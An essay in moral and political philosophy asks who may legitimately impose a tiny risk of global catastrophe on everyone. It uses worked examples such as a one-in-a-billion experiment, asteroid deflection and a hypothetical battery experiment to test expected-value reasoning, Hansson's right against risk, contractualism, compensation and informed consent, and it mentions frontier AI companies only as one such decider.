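# Consent and legitimacy when one institution imposes a small risk on all of humanity

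## The question: who may take a small risk for everyone?

Imposing a risk means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Most such risks are local. A driver imposes a risk on pedestrians, and the owner of a chemical plant imposes one on the households downwind. A few activities impose a risk on everyone alive. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion after its physicists had investigated whether the blast might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it very probably would not. Particle colliders, experiments on dangerous viruses, schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have since raised similar worries. Two branches of philosophy are relevant to such risks. The ethics of risk concerns when one person may endanger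 another, and the theory of political legitimacy concerns what entitles anyone to decide for others.

In each of these cases, a single institution decides to take a risk that has, or that it believes has, a small probability of catastrophe. The harm would reach everybody, including people who moved away or refused the benefit. A collider's worst outcome, for example, would affect people with no interest in physics as much as the people who run it. Many of the people at risk do not exist yet, so nobody can ask for their consent. A danger to the whole species is the extreme case of the societal hazards that Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, separated from individual hazards. Societal hazards, such as liquefied gas facilities, tend to reach people without their choosing, while people mostly choose individual hazards, such as a diet high in saturated fat.

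Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, identified three roles in almost every decision about risk: the people exposed, the people who benefit and the people who decide. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, developed a method for finding ethically troubling combinations of these roles. When the risk is global, the decider is also exposed and would die with everyone else. This gives some protection against recklessness, but less than it seems, because the decider alone had a choice and often stands to gain more than most people from going ahead.

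### One chance in a billion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk". One is the probability of an unwanted event. Another, used in professional risk analysis, is that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. If the measure is the number of people killed, the product is the expected number of deaths, which can be large even when the probability is tiny.

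Suppose an experiment has one chance in a billion of killing all 8 billion people alive. Then:

10⁻⁹ × 8,000,000,000 = 8 expected deaths

The population is slightly larger. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for July 2026, which would make the answer 8.2.

For any one person, the same experiment adds a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, which is too small for any sensible person to change their plans over. The Salt Lake Tribune's *how deadly are various activities* (2023) equates a one-in-a-million chance of death with driving about 240 miles in the United States, or flying thousands of miles by commercial jet. One in a billion is a thousandth of that, or about a quarter of a mile by car or a few miles by air. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026)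 gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which would make one in a billion equal to roughly a tenth of a mile of driving, although that rate counts everyone killed on the roads, not only the people in the car.

Eight expected deaths here means a one-in-a-billion chance that everybody dies and an overwhelming likelihood that nobody does. The physicist Adrian Kent gave a reason to take that figure seriously when he examined the safety case for a collider in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He started from two principles that he took to be standard in risk analysis. The first is risk aversion, which means treating a gamble as at least as bad as the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. The second is that the harm to society from deaths grows at least in proportion to their number, so that killing 8 billion people is at least a billion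 times as bad as killing eight. Together they imply that a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing eight people for certain. If the authorities would forbid an experiment that was certain to kill eight members of the public, they should not approve the one-in-a-billion version because the probability looks small.

Not everyone will accept this use of expected deaths. Some people would give extra weight to avoiding very large disasters, so they might prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death to a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty, although the second has half the expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as an objection to simple averaging that it rules out this preference. For these people, the figure of eight expected deaths understates how bad the risk is. Others will think the figure is given too much weight. Decision theorists tend to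 distrust multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms, because a large enough imagined harm could then forbid almost anything. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses a one-in-a-million risk from a new AI model, which comes to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that number very serious weight but does not treat it as settling the question alone, and this seems the right way to use the figure of eight as well.

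Counting future people could make the total much larger. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all amounts to an expected loss of 10 million lives. But extinction would prevent these people from existing, so it is hard to say who would suffer the loss. Kent, who counts future lives, concedes this difficulty. The difficulty does not arise for people who will be born in any case and will live with radioactive fallout or an altered climate. British guidelines on radioactive waste, which Kent cites, require that people living at any future time get at least as much protection as people alive now.

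### Known and uncertain probabilities

The calculation took the one-in-a-billion probability as given. Decision theorists speak of a decision under risk when the decider knows the relevant probabilities, and of a decision under uncertainty when the decider knows them only roughly or not at all. Sven Ove Hansson, a leading philosopher of risk, doubts that probabilities are often known outside textbook examples with fair dice and coins. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that when people call something a decision under risk, they have usually chosen to treat an estimate as exact. He gives the example of someone who carefully checks a revolver and says they know it is unloaded. If another person then points it at their head and asks whether to pull the trigger, they may reasonably say no and start talking about probabilities again. An expert's precise figure does not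 remove the problem, because experts make mistakes, and for a layperson the chance that the expert is wrong may be the largest part of the danger.

That chance can be put into the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The full probability is:

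P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's figure, P(X | A), is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, about a thousand times the first. The expected deaths rise from eight to about 8,000, almost all of them from the possibility of error.

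There is some evidence for the flaw rate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is close to guesswork. If it were one in a million instead, the total would only double, to two in a billion. The true probability might also be lower than the report's. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion can be only slightly too high, but it can be far too low. A second, independent argument for safety helps, because the case for safety would then fail only if both arguments did.

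A safety report may also offer a risk bound, a ceiling that its authors argue the probability does not exceed. The true probability may be far lower than the bound, or zero. Kent recommends judging a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the probability were exactly that high.

For AI, even a credible bound on the risk is missing, and Häggström holds that no reliable estimates exist for the release of new models. Someone still has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public life, treats rough and disputed expert judgments as the normal material of risk management, and argues that there is no alternative to them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. But whoever decides under such uncertainty must also choose how much allowance to make for error. That choice largely determines whether the experiment happens, and few of the people exposed to the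 risk will ever see it made.

### Four questions that get confused

Whether the risk is small depends on whether we consider only its probability or also the number of lives at stake. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* gives a one-in-a-billion chance of running over a pedestrian as an example of an obviously acceptable risk of driving. The experiment above has the same probability, but with 8 billion lives at stake instead of one.

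Whether a risk is worth taking depends on its benefits and the alternatives, and people dispute whose benefits count. One standard requires only that the gains to somebody outweigh the risk, while another requires that each exposed person gain enough to make up for their own exposure. A risk need not be small to be worth taking, since a dangerous operation on a dying patient often is, and even a tiny risk is not worth taking if it brings no benefit.

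One question is whether the people exposed to the risk agree to it. In the demanding sense, agreement means informed consent, where a person understands the risk, is free to refuse it, and accepts it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The proposal is terrible and the family says no, but the driver did ask. Häggström criticizes the leading AI companies for not asking the people they put at risk.

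The question of legitimacy is whether the decider has the right to decide, and good answers to the other three questions do not settle it. Imagine that astronomers find an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of striking the Earth in thirty years and killing everyone. A private company owns a spacecraft that could push it away. The manoeuvre would end the danger, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of steering the asteroid into the Earth. Expected deaths would fall from 8,000 to 8. The risk is small and clearly worth taking, and most people would probably agree to it. The company's board launches the spacecraft the following month without asking anyone.

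The board made a good choice, but it had no right to make it. Thirty years was plenty of time to show the calculations to governments and other astronomers. Being correct cannot have entitled the company to act, because a rival with a faulty calculation would have been just as confident. The people whose lives were at stake could not have told the two companies apart or stopped either one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the political philosopher John Simmons draws a similar distinction for states. It may be morally better to have a state than to have none, but that does not give a particular state the right to rule particular people. Simmons thinks only their actual consent could give it that right, though one can accept his distinction without requiring actual consent.

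There is a serious opposing view that authority comes from results. Joseph Raz, another philosopher of law and politics, argued that an authority is justified when people are likely to act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow its directives than if they rely on their own judgment. A company that was the best judge of asteroids might pass this test, but it would have to be reliable, and one sound decision does not establish that. The right to decide also seems to depend partly on whether there was time to ask. If impact were a week away and there were no time to convene anyone, few people would blame the company for launching.

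A decision can also be legitimate but unwise, as when a parliament with every right to decide approves a foolish experiment.

### Legitimacy and acceptance

Legitimacy here means the right to make a decision that others must live with. The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently, calling a regime legitimate when the people living under it believe in its authority. That belief helps explain why some institutions last, but it is better to call it acceptance. An institution can have legitimacy without acceptance, as when it has a sound claim to decide but faces angry crowds. Lack of opposition doesn't establish legitimacy either, since an institution can avoid opposition by keeping its experiment secret, which doesn't give it the right to run the experiment.

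Some theorists don't divide the two so cleanly. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. On that view, public opinion bears on whether power is legitimate. Even so, a survey showing that most people are untroubled doesn't establish whether they knew what they were accepting, or whether objecting would have changed anything.

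### Four proposed sources of legitimacy, and the cases

Hansson starts from the idea that each person has a moral claim not to be put at risk by others, though sufficient reason can override that claim. There are four main proposals for what would give one institution the right to take a risk for everyone.

- **Consent:** each exposed person agrees, although a veto for every individual would block almost any large undertaking.
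- **Compensation:** the decider pays people for their exposure, or for the harm if it comes.
- **Democratic authorization:** a body entitled to decide for a group permits the risk on the group's behalf, and its decision binds members who disagree.
- **Global consultation:** the decider seeks the views of people in all the countries exposed before acting, without necessarily giving any of them the power to refuse.

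Six cases test these proposals under different conditions. In the first atomic bomb test, a government made the decision in secret during a war. The atmospheric nuclear tests that followed are an imperfect fit because fallout threatened to cause scattered cancers rather than kill everyone, but the harm was real, other governments formally objected, and some of the people exposed eventually received money. Physicists argued publicly over numbers for the Brookhaven collider in the United States, and the dispute was mainly about who should decide how small a risk was small enough. In pathogen research, the decision rests largely with the bodies that fund the work. Solar geoengineering, the proposal to reflect sunlight away from the Earth, is the case in which researchers have had to ask identifiable communities that could refuse. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems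 at a given time, differs from the other cases because private companies make the decision, and they make it again with each new model. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a comparison for those companies because the governments that gave it authority and money can withdraw both.

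## When is it permissible to expose other people to risk?

Moral philosophers have mostly discussed actions whose results the agent knows in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual division of labour, in which ethics evaluates each definite outcome and decision theory combines those evaluations with probabilities to work out what to do. Hansson rejects this division because it leaves out facts about the people involved. It matters, for example, whether someone risks their own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune, even if the odds and the fortune are the same. The encyclopedia compares throwing a brick at a person from a high building with throwing one off without checking whether anyone is below. Calculating probabilities does not obviously capture the moral difference between these acts.

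A hypothetical case helps show where the main theories disagree. Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment with a one-in-100-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, which comes to 80 expected deaths. If all goes well, the experiment will lead to a slightly better phone battery, worth $2 to each of the billion people in the countries that will use it and one cent to each of the other 7 billion. Suppose also that people price small risks to their own lives at $10 million per expected death, so the risk costs each person ten cents.

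| | People | Benefit | Cost of the risk | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person in the battery countries | 1 billion | $2.00 | $0.10 | +$1.90 |
| Each person elsewhere | 7 billion | $0.01 | $0.10 | −$0.09 |
| World total | 8 billion | $2.07 billion | $0.80 billion | +$1.27 billion |

The prices are crude. In particular, they treat the end of humanity as 8 billion separate deaths and nothing more.

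### Weighing total risk against total benefit

Standard risk analysis would approve the battery experiment, because the total benefit is more than twice the total cost. The usual argument for this approach is that it works best in the long run. Hansson gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance variations even out, so compulsory belts will save about 100 lives a year.

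A single experiment offers no such assurance. Hansson allows that one can sometimes treat a rare decision as part of a large group and minimize expected deaths across the group. But he thinks some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large to even out, even if every human decision followed the same rule. Extinction is the clearest case, since there would be no later decisions to make up for the loss. The long-run argument for averaging therefore fails here, but that doesn't show that averaging is wrong, because a lower chance of disaster is better than a higher one even when the choice comes only once.

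Judging an act by what actually happens, without using probabilities, leads to conclusions few people would accept. Hansson considers an engineer who sends a very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, her decision counts as right. This approach also can't guide a laboratory that must decide before the outcome is known.

Hansson's more damaging objection is that adding up risks and benefits ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and about ten if the gas is released, so adding up the risks requires the manager to send him in. Hansson claims only that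 a rational person might refuse to do this because it would be unfair to the repairman, not that it would be wrong.

The battery experiment spreads its risk evenly, but not its benefits. People outside the battery countries bear 70 of the 80 expected deaths and receive about 3% of the benefit. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, contrasts risk analysis with mainstream normative economics, which does not let one person's gain outweigh another person's loss. Such an economist would not approve taking ten cents from a farmer against her will to give a richer person two dollars. Yet risk analysis can approve exposing the farmer to a danger she would pay ten cents to avoid. Analysts could give extra weight to the losses of people who gain little, but Hansson complains that they usually ignore distribution or add it as an afterthought.

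### A right against risk

Hansson starts from each person's right not to have others put their health or property at risk. Ordinary risk analysis requires only good reasons for accepting the risk as such, but Hansson asks for good reasons why a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, should have to face it.

Ms Smith's right not to be killed cannot rule out every act that makes her death slightly more likely, because then nobody could drive a car in her town. One solution is to ignore any probability below a set limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Nozick found this unconvincing in a tradition that counts stealing even a penny as a violation of rights. If there is no minimum size for a harm, it is hard to see why there should be a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a small chance of a great harm need not be treated like a small harm,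 but he finds no basis in theories of rights for deciding where to put the limit. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that any such limit would be implausible if it ignored benefits.

A limit on each person's risk is especially unhelpful when everyone faces the same danger. The most common proposals Hansson reports for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million. Each person's risk from the battery experiment is far below both, and it would still be far below both if the experiment were ten times as dangerous, with 800 expected deaths.

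Judith Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, illustrates the distinction with a person who uses someone else's property to save a life. This infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, because there is a good reason for it. The distinction explains how a driver can permissibly endanger pedestrians even though they have a right against it. It also fits Hansson's insistence that the right is overridden and not cancelled, so the driver may still owe the pedestrians something, such as care at the wheel. Its weakness is that it does not specify which reasons are good enough, so a laboratory and the people it endangers could both accept it and still disagree about whether the laboratory's experiment is permissible.

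A risk that leads to no harm may also seem not to infringe anyone's rights. Steigleder describes the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's argument that risks are not themselves harms. Suppose that 25% of the workers exposed to a toxin will develop a lung disease because of some feature of their bodies. Each worker either has the feature or lacks it, and the 25% figure reflects our ignorance of which workers have it. A physics experiment may be similar, in that the laws of nature either allow it to cause a catastrophe or they don't. If they don't, the experiment never endangered anyone in this sense.

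Perry nevertheless thinks that imposing a risk can infringe rights, because people have an interest in their basic interests being secure, as well as in those interests themselves. In *Risk and justice*, a thesis on how societies should share risk, Cai (2023) argues that subjecting people to risk sets back their interest in autonomy. On either account, people can object to the battery experiment even if it turns out to be harmless, because the laboratory risked their lives without knowing that it would be.

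### From a right to a fair exchange

If the right can give way, we need to know when. Hansson calls this the exemption problem and works through five versions of an answer. They all begin "Nobody should be exposed to a risk unless", and they continue as follows:

1. "it is outweighed by a greater benefit."
2. "it is outweighed by a greater benefit for herself."
3. she has such a benefit, or the risk comes from a system that exposes several people to the same risk, and she gains more from the system than the risk costs her.
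4. the risk is "part of a social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."
5. the risk is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

If the rule requires only a greater benefit, it goes back to weighing totals and permits the battery experiment. Adding "for herself" means that each person exposed to the risk must benefit. This protects the 7 billion people who would lose by the experiment, but it would also prohibit driving. A stranger's drive across Stockholm endangers Hansson without benefiting him, and Hansson's own drives don't benefit the stranger.

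Driving becomes permissible again when people can exchange the same risk. Hansson accepts the danger from other people's cars and in return may drive himself, which leaves everyone better off. But this only covers exchanges of the same kind of risk. He also describes a woman who breathes the emissions of a nearby factory but never uses its product. Someone who lives near a distant factory uses that product, and she uses what the distant factory makes. Each benefits from a risk that the other bears, though the risks are different and the two may never meet. The idea of a social system for risk-taking allows such exchanges, including much longer chains.

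An arrangement can benefit everyone and still be very unfair. Hansson imagines a society whose upper class leads a protected life while its lower class does the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Everybody gains, so the arrangement satisfies the fourth version. Requiring the arrangement to be "equitable" rules it out, because each person then has a claim to a fair share of the advantages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an equitable system might also have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

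Hansson calls the final version preliminary and leaves open how to measure a fair share. His 2013 book, *The Ethics of Risk*, again starts with a right that can be overridden, then moves to reciprocal risks and then to justice, but it adds equal influence alongside justice. That addition seems necessary, because a benevolent dictator could distribute risks and benefits fairly without letting anyone else affect the outcome.

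### Paying for the risk

Nozick proposed permitting some risky acts on condition that the people harmed are compensated. He counted compensation as full if it leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened. This would let people drive without anyone having to set a limit on the acceptable probability of harm, and it would put the cost of accidents on those who cause them.

It also makes payment seem like a substitute for consent. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of someone who points a six-chambered gun, loaded with five rounds, at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger. Paying for the injury in full would not make this acceptable. He quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's worry that compensation could become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". Nozick himself recognized that some people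 would still fear an accident even if they were sure of full compensation.

Compensation after the event is impossible if the event kills everyone, but the laboratory could pay in advance. Paying each person outside the battery countries nine cents would offset their expected loss and cost $630 million in total. People in the battery countries could cover this at 63 cents each and still come out $1.27 ahead. But a payment that only cancels the loss gives outsiders no share of the gain, so the arrangement would resemble Hansson's two-class society. Outsiders would also have had no chance to refuse the money and the risk together.

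### What nobody could reasonably reject

Contract theorists ask which rules people would agree to live under. Some imagine people choosing without knowing what position they will occupy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two well-known theories of this kind, which give opposite answers about the battery. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that the chance of occupying a position equals the share of people who have it. A chooser would then have a one-in-eight chance of living in a battery country and an expected benefit of about 26 cents against a ten-cent risk, so she should accept. John Rawls assumed that choosers know nothing about these chances and would make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to this one decision, his rule favours people outside the battery countries, who are better off without the experiment, so she should refuse. Hansson objects that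 we cannot assume all the choosers would follow one rule for decisions under uncertainty, and that nobody has shown how people who follow different rules could reach agreement. He adds that if they did all follow the same rule, that rule would determine the outcome more than the contract would.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which does not rely on imagined ignorance, holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer illustrates this with the case of Bob, whose death would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so the ten million cannot add their discomforts together. Bob's objection to dying is far stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort, so a principle allowing his death can reasonably be rejected.

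Risk complicates the comparison because people's objections change once the harm occurs. Endörfer discusses air travel over people who never fly. Suppose ten million of them live beneath flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris over a lifetime. Before any accident, each can object only to a tiny risk, while a would-be passenger can object that banning flights would take away all the benefits of flying. *Ex ante* contractualism, which judges by these prospects, permits the flights. But about ten people will be hurt. One of them might be Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. *Ex post* contractualism gives the injury its full weight even though nobody yet knows who will suffer it. On that view, Jeb's objection outweighs any passenger's, so the flights are wrong unless the victims receive enough compensation.

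The battery experiment is permissible if we judge it by each person's prospects, because forbidding it costs someone in a battery country $1.90, while allowing it costs someone elsewhere nine cents. The 7 billion people elsewhere cannot combine their complaints, under the same rule that protected Bob from the crowd. It is also unclear whether they could insist on payment. Paying each of them nine cents would cost each beneficiary 63 cents, and each outsider can complain only about their own nine cents. The outsiders' best reply is that nine cents may matter more to a very poor person than 63 cents does to a rich one.

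Judging by the eventual victim sounds much stricter, but it is unclear whether the strict rule would apply to this experiment. Endörfer, who defends this approach for routine activities such as flying, applies the rule only to foreseeable harms. He says a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has a probability of roughly 1/*n* of suffering it, which he says amounts to near-certainty that at least one person will. Those two tests give the same answer for falling debris, which hits people independently, but not for an experiment that kills either everyone or nobody. An individual risk of one in 100 million is 80 times one in 8 billion, so the deaths are foreseeable by the first test. But the chance that anyone will die is also only one in 100 million, which is far from the near-certainty the second test requires.

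A factory might release a pollutant that gives each of the 8 billion people a separate one-in-100-million chance of a fatal cancer. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths, 80, are the same as in the battery experiment. But with the pollutant, about 80 people will almost certainly die, so *ex post* contractualism forbids releasing it to make a better battery. If a harm is foreseeable only when it is nearly certain to have a victim, this prohibition does not cover the battery experiment, even though the experiment might kill everyone. Endörfer notes that contractualists disagree about how to discount harms that are not foreseeable.

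A contractualist could defend this result by arguing that someone will have to live with the cancer and we owe that person a justification, whereas the experiment will very probably have no victim. But this defence gives people no special protection against the largest disasters. It also conflicts with Kent's principles, which imply that a gamble on killing everyone is at least as bad as killing, with certainty, the number of people the gamble would kill in expectation.

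### Sharing the burden

Yunmeng Cai's *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022) addresses what a society owes people such as Jeb. Cai objects that theories of social insurance take risks as given, although many risks are by-products of institutions that the society chose. Cai holds that a society may impose such a risk only if it guarantees victims enough compensation to reduce the harm to a reasonable extent. Cai argues in part that people could reasonably reject a risky practice if a safer one would bring them a similar benefit. Compensation works like added safety because it makes the bad outcome less bad.

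Endörfer agrees that we need something like this guarantee, but he doubts that *ex ante* contractualism can support it. Suppose a full remedy for Jeb's injury costs $500,000. Society could promise that sum to anyone hit by debris, or it could give everyone beneath the flight paths 50 cents now and nothing later. If the risk is one in a million, both options are worth an average of 50 cents to each person beforehand, so someone who cared only about that average would have no reason to prefer the promise. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that 50 cents was all he was owed.

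A natural reply is that most people are cautious and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a larger payment in advance, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying this to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while insuring the expected ten victims would cost $5 million. Endörfer points out that contractualists cannot object to the total, however decisive it looks, because they may consider only what each contributor pays, and with enough contributors each share could be modest. His argument is consistent, though a reader might take it as a reason to doubt the ban on adding up different people's complaints.

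Cai's guarantee suits accidents that leave most people alive to look after the victims. A laboratory that might kill everyone can only pay people in advance, which Endörfer finds callous in Jeb's case. There would be no injured farmer to confront afterwards, but only because everyone would be dead.

### Countries without laboratories

Hansson's examples concern people who use the same roads or buy one another's products. It is less clear what people in a country with no major laboratory receive in exchange for the risk from a laboratory in another country. If the exchange worked as it does for driving, they would gain the right to run an equally dangerous experiment of their own, which is worth little to a country that cannot afford one. A Jotwell review of John Oberdiek's work on imposing risk raises a similar problem about people who walk but never drive. The reviewer accepts that they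 may have a stronger complaint than people who do both, and says that such cases show the need for constraints of distributive justice.

It would also be alarming if countries did use the right. If 200 countries each ran one experiment with a one-in-100-million chance of killing everyone, the combined probability would be about two in a million, or 16,000 expected deaths. Traffic also becomes more dangerous as more people drive, but those people get a great deal of travel in return.

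Countries might instead exchange different risks, as the neighbours of the two factories do. But it is hard to find a risk that a poor country imposes on the countries with laboratories and that they could sensibly be said to accept in return for the experiment. Most of the dangers a poor country creates, such as unsafe mines, affect its own population. Its greenhouse gas emissions affect everyone, but so do those of the countries with laboratories.

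The best defence of Hansson's criterion is that its final version requires only that the exposed person belong to an equitable system that works to her advantage, even if she imposes no risk herself. A farmer in a country without laboratories may use vaccines, weather forecasts and a phone that depend on research done elsewhere. If the system is scientific research as a whole, she probably gains far more from it than the ten cents her share of this risk costs.

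The difficulty is deciding what belongs to the system. In criticizing averaging, Hansson observes that grouping decisions differently can change what we decide. For example, protecting workers against radiation may get a different priority among radiation problems than among workplace problems. His own criterion has the same problem. The battery experiment may pass if we group it with vaccines, but it fails if we consider it alone. A laboratory could defend almost any experiment by pointing to the past benefits of science.

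It would be sensible to count only the benefits that depend on allowing this kind of risk. This would exclude vaccines, because we can have them without experiments that might kill everyone. The people who gain from the battery would then have to share the proceeds. An equal division would leave everyone about 16 cents better off, but each resident of the battery countries would give up $1.74 of the $1.90 they stood to gain. The division could be fair without being equal, but a token payment would not satisfy the criterion.

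Steigleder's test is more restrictive. It allows a lasting practice to impose serious risks if the practice prevents greater ones and leaves each affected person's rights better protected overall. The practice may not endanger some people merely to increase the opportunities of others. Deflecting a dangerous asteroid could pass, but making a better battery could not. He also requires the community to act as an insurer, with those who gain most contributing most. He applies this to single societies, which he admits is a simplification. No world authority collects such contributions, so even a practice that passed the rest of his test would lack the insurance he thinks it needs. He discusses catastrophic risks only briefly, saying that it may be right to take precautions that are too strong rather than too weak.

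### What future people could exchange

People not yet born cannot endanger us, so we cannot exchange risks with them directly. They could still belong to a chain in which each generation accepts some danger from its predecessors, inherits knowledge, buildings and institutions in return, and passes some danger on to its successors. Neighbours of distant factories exchange risks in a similar way, without ever dealing with each other directly.

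Whether the chain is fair depends on how long the benefits last. A new vaccine may help people for centuries. Electricity from a nuclear plant is used at once, but the waste stays dangerous for a very long time. Later generations gain only from whatever lasting wealth the electricity helped create. The battery will probably be obsolete within a few decades, so people born after that would get almost nothing in return for any damage the experiment left.

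Contractualists can take these people into account without asking what they can offer us. Endörfer explains that contractualists consider the reasons anyone in a certain position would have, and do not need to identify the actual person. Someone living beside leaking waste in 500 years occupies such a position whether or not she can do anything for us. Contractualism is therefore a better guide than exchange when we consider harm to people who will exist.

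Extinction is harder for both approaches to address, since people who never exist receive no unfair share and can hardly be in a position to object. Expected-value weighing can include the loss of their lives even if no one has a complaint. It doesn't consider whose lives are at stake, which made it a poor guide in the gas leak case but is an advantage here, at least for those who think that lives which never begin should count.

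## Why everyone's consent cannot be had, and what might replace it

A laboratory could share the proceeds of the battery experiment fairly and still endanger people who never agreed to it. In a hospital, the lack of consent would usually be enough to rule out a procedure, because doctors may not impose a serious risk on a competent patient without her permission, however much good it would do. The obvious proposal is to apply the same rule to risks that affect everyone.

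### What consent requires in medicine

*Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) describes three components of informed consent. The threshold component requires that the patient be competent to decide and free from coercion. The information component requires that the doctor disclose what matters and that the patient understand it. The consent component concerns the decision itself. On the stricter view, the patient must actually authorize the procedure, and going through the correct steps is not enough.

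According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient with no medical training can veto treatment that any number of expert physicians recommend. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. A patient may also withdraw her consent after giving it, unlike someone who has sold a car or cast a vote.

Courts have used three standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know, given her values. If a laboratory followed the first standard, physicists would decide what everyone else hears about the danger. It could hardly meet the third, which would require tailoring its explanation to 8 billion sets of values.

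People can consent to a risk even when nobody can reliably estimate its probability, as long as the researchers are open about their ignorance. Spruit and her co-authors point out that volunteers in drug trials do this when they agree to treatments whose effects nobody yet knows.

Medicine also makes exceptions to consent, but they may not cover the laboratory. American federal rules let review boards waive consent for some research that involves no more than minimal risk. Outside medicine, authorities change traffic rules, with large effects on accidents, without asking each citizen. The laboratory could argue that it need not ask either, since the battery experiment adds only one chance in 100 million to anyone's risk of dying. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for consent also grows when an intervention is controversial or has a high impact, and when the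 practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision, all of which could be true of the laboratory. Medical researchers also cannot waive consent themselves and must get the waiver from a board.

### Hansson's case against extending the rule

Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not suit engineering projects, land-use planning or other decisions that affect people as a group. One reason is that a company often cannot tell exactly whom a project will affect. This is less of a problem when the risk is global, because everyone now alive is exposed to it, but people who are not yet born still cannot be identified.

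Consent is harder to apply when a risk falls on people as a group. A surgeon can operate only on patients who agree, but a laboratory whose work might end the world cannot limit that risk to people who accept it. One person's refusal must therefore either stop the work for everyone or have no effect.

If one person's refusal binds everyone else, almost nothing can go ahead. Suppose that only one person in a billion would refuse the battery experiment, and that people decide independently. Among 8 billion people there would be eight refusals on average, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,000. Anyone who knew their consent was essential could also demand a large share of the proceeds for it. Hansson warned of "a society of stalemates", in which you can forbid me to drive through your town and I can forbid you to heat your house with coal.

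The asteroid is a better test of a universal veto than the battery, because losing the battery would matter little and some readers will think that experiment deserves a veto. One refusal would stop the company from deflecting the asteroid and leave everyone facing 8,000 expected deaths instead of 8. But people who want the launch could also veto the delay, since it puts them at risk too. When every option carries a risk, a rule requiring unanimous consent forbids all of them.

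If the laboratory settled for the agreement of 99% of humanity, it would still be exposing 80 million people to the risk without their consent. Perhaps so large a majority has the right to decide for everyone, but that right would come from the authority of majorities, and we would need an argument for that authority.

Hansson's most important objection is that informed consent directs attention to whether the public will accept a finished proposal. He thinks people should take part in the whole decision, including working out the alternatives. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, gives a reason this matters more for technology than for medicine. Patients and doctors mostly agree that health is worth pursuing, while people often dispute what a technology is for. Opponents of antennas for third-generation mobile phones complained that existing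 antennas were good enough for messages and that the new ones were "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asking them whether they accepted the health risk would have missed much of their complaint. Asveld recommends a fuller procedure than medicine uses, in which each individual has less power to decide the outcome.

Hansson keeps informed consent for people a company deals with individually, such as customers and employees. Spruit and colleagues accept this division and study workers and consumers who handle nanomaterials, whose dangers are poorly understood. A laboratory could likewise ask its own staff for consent, but that would leave out about 8 billion other people.

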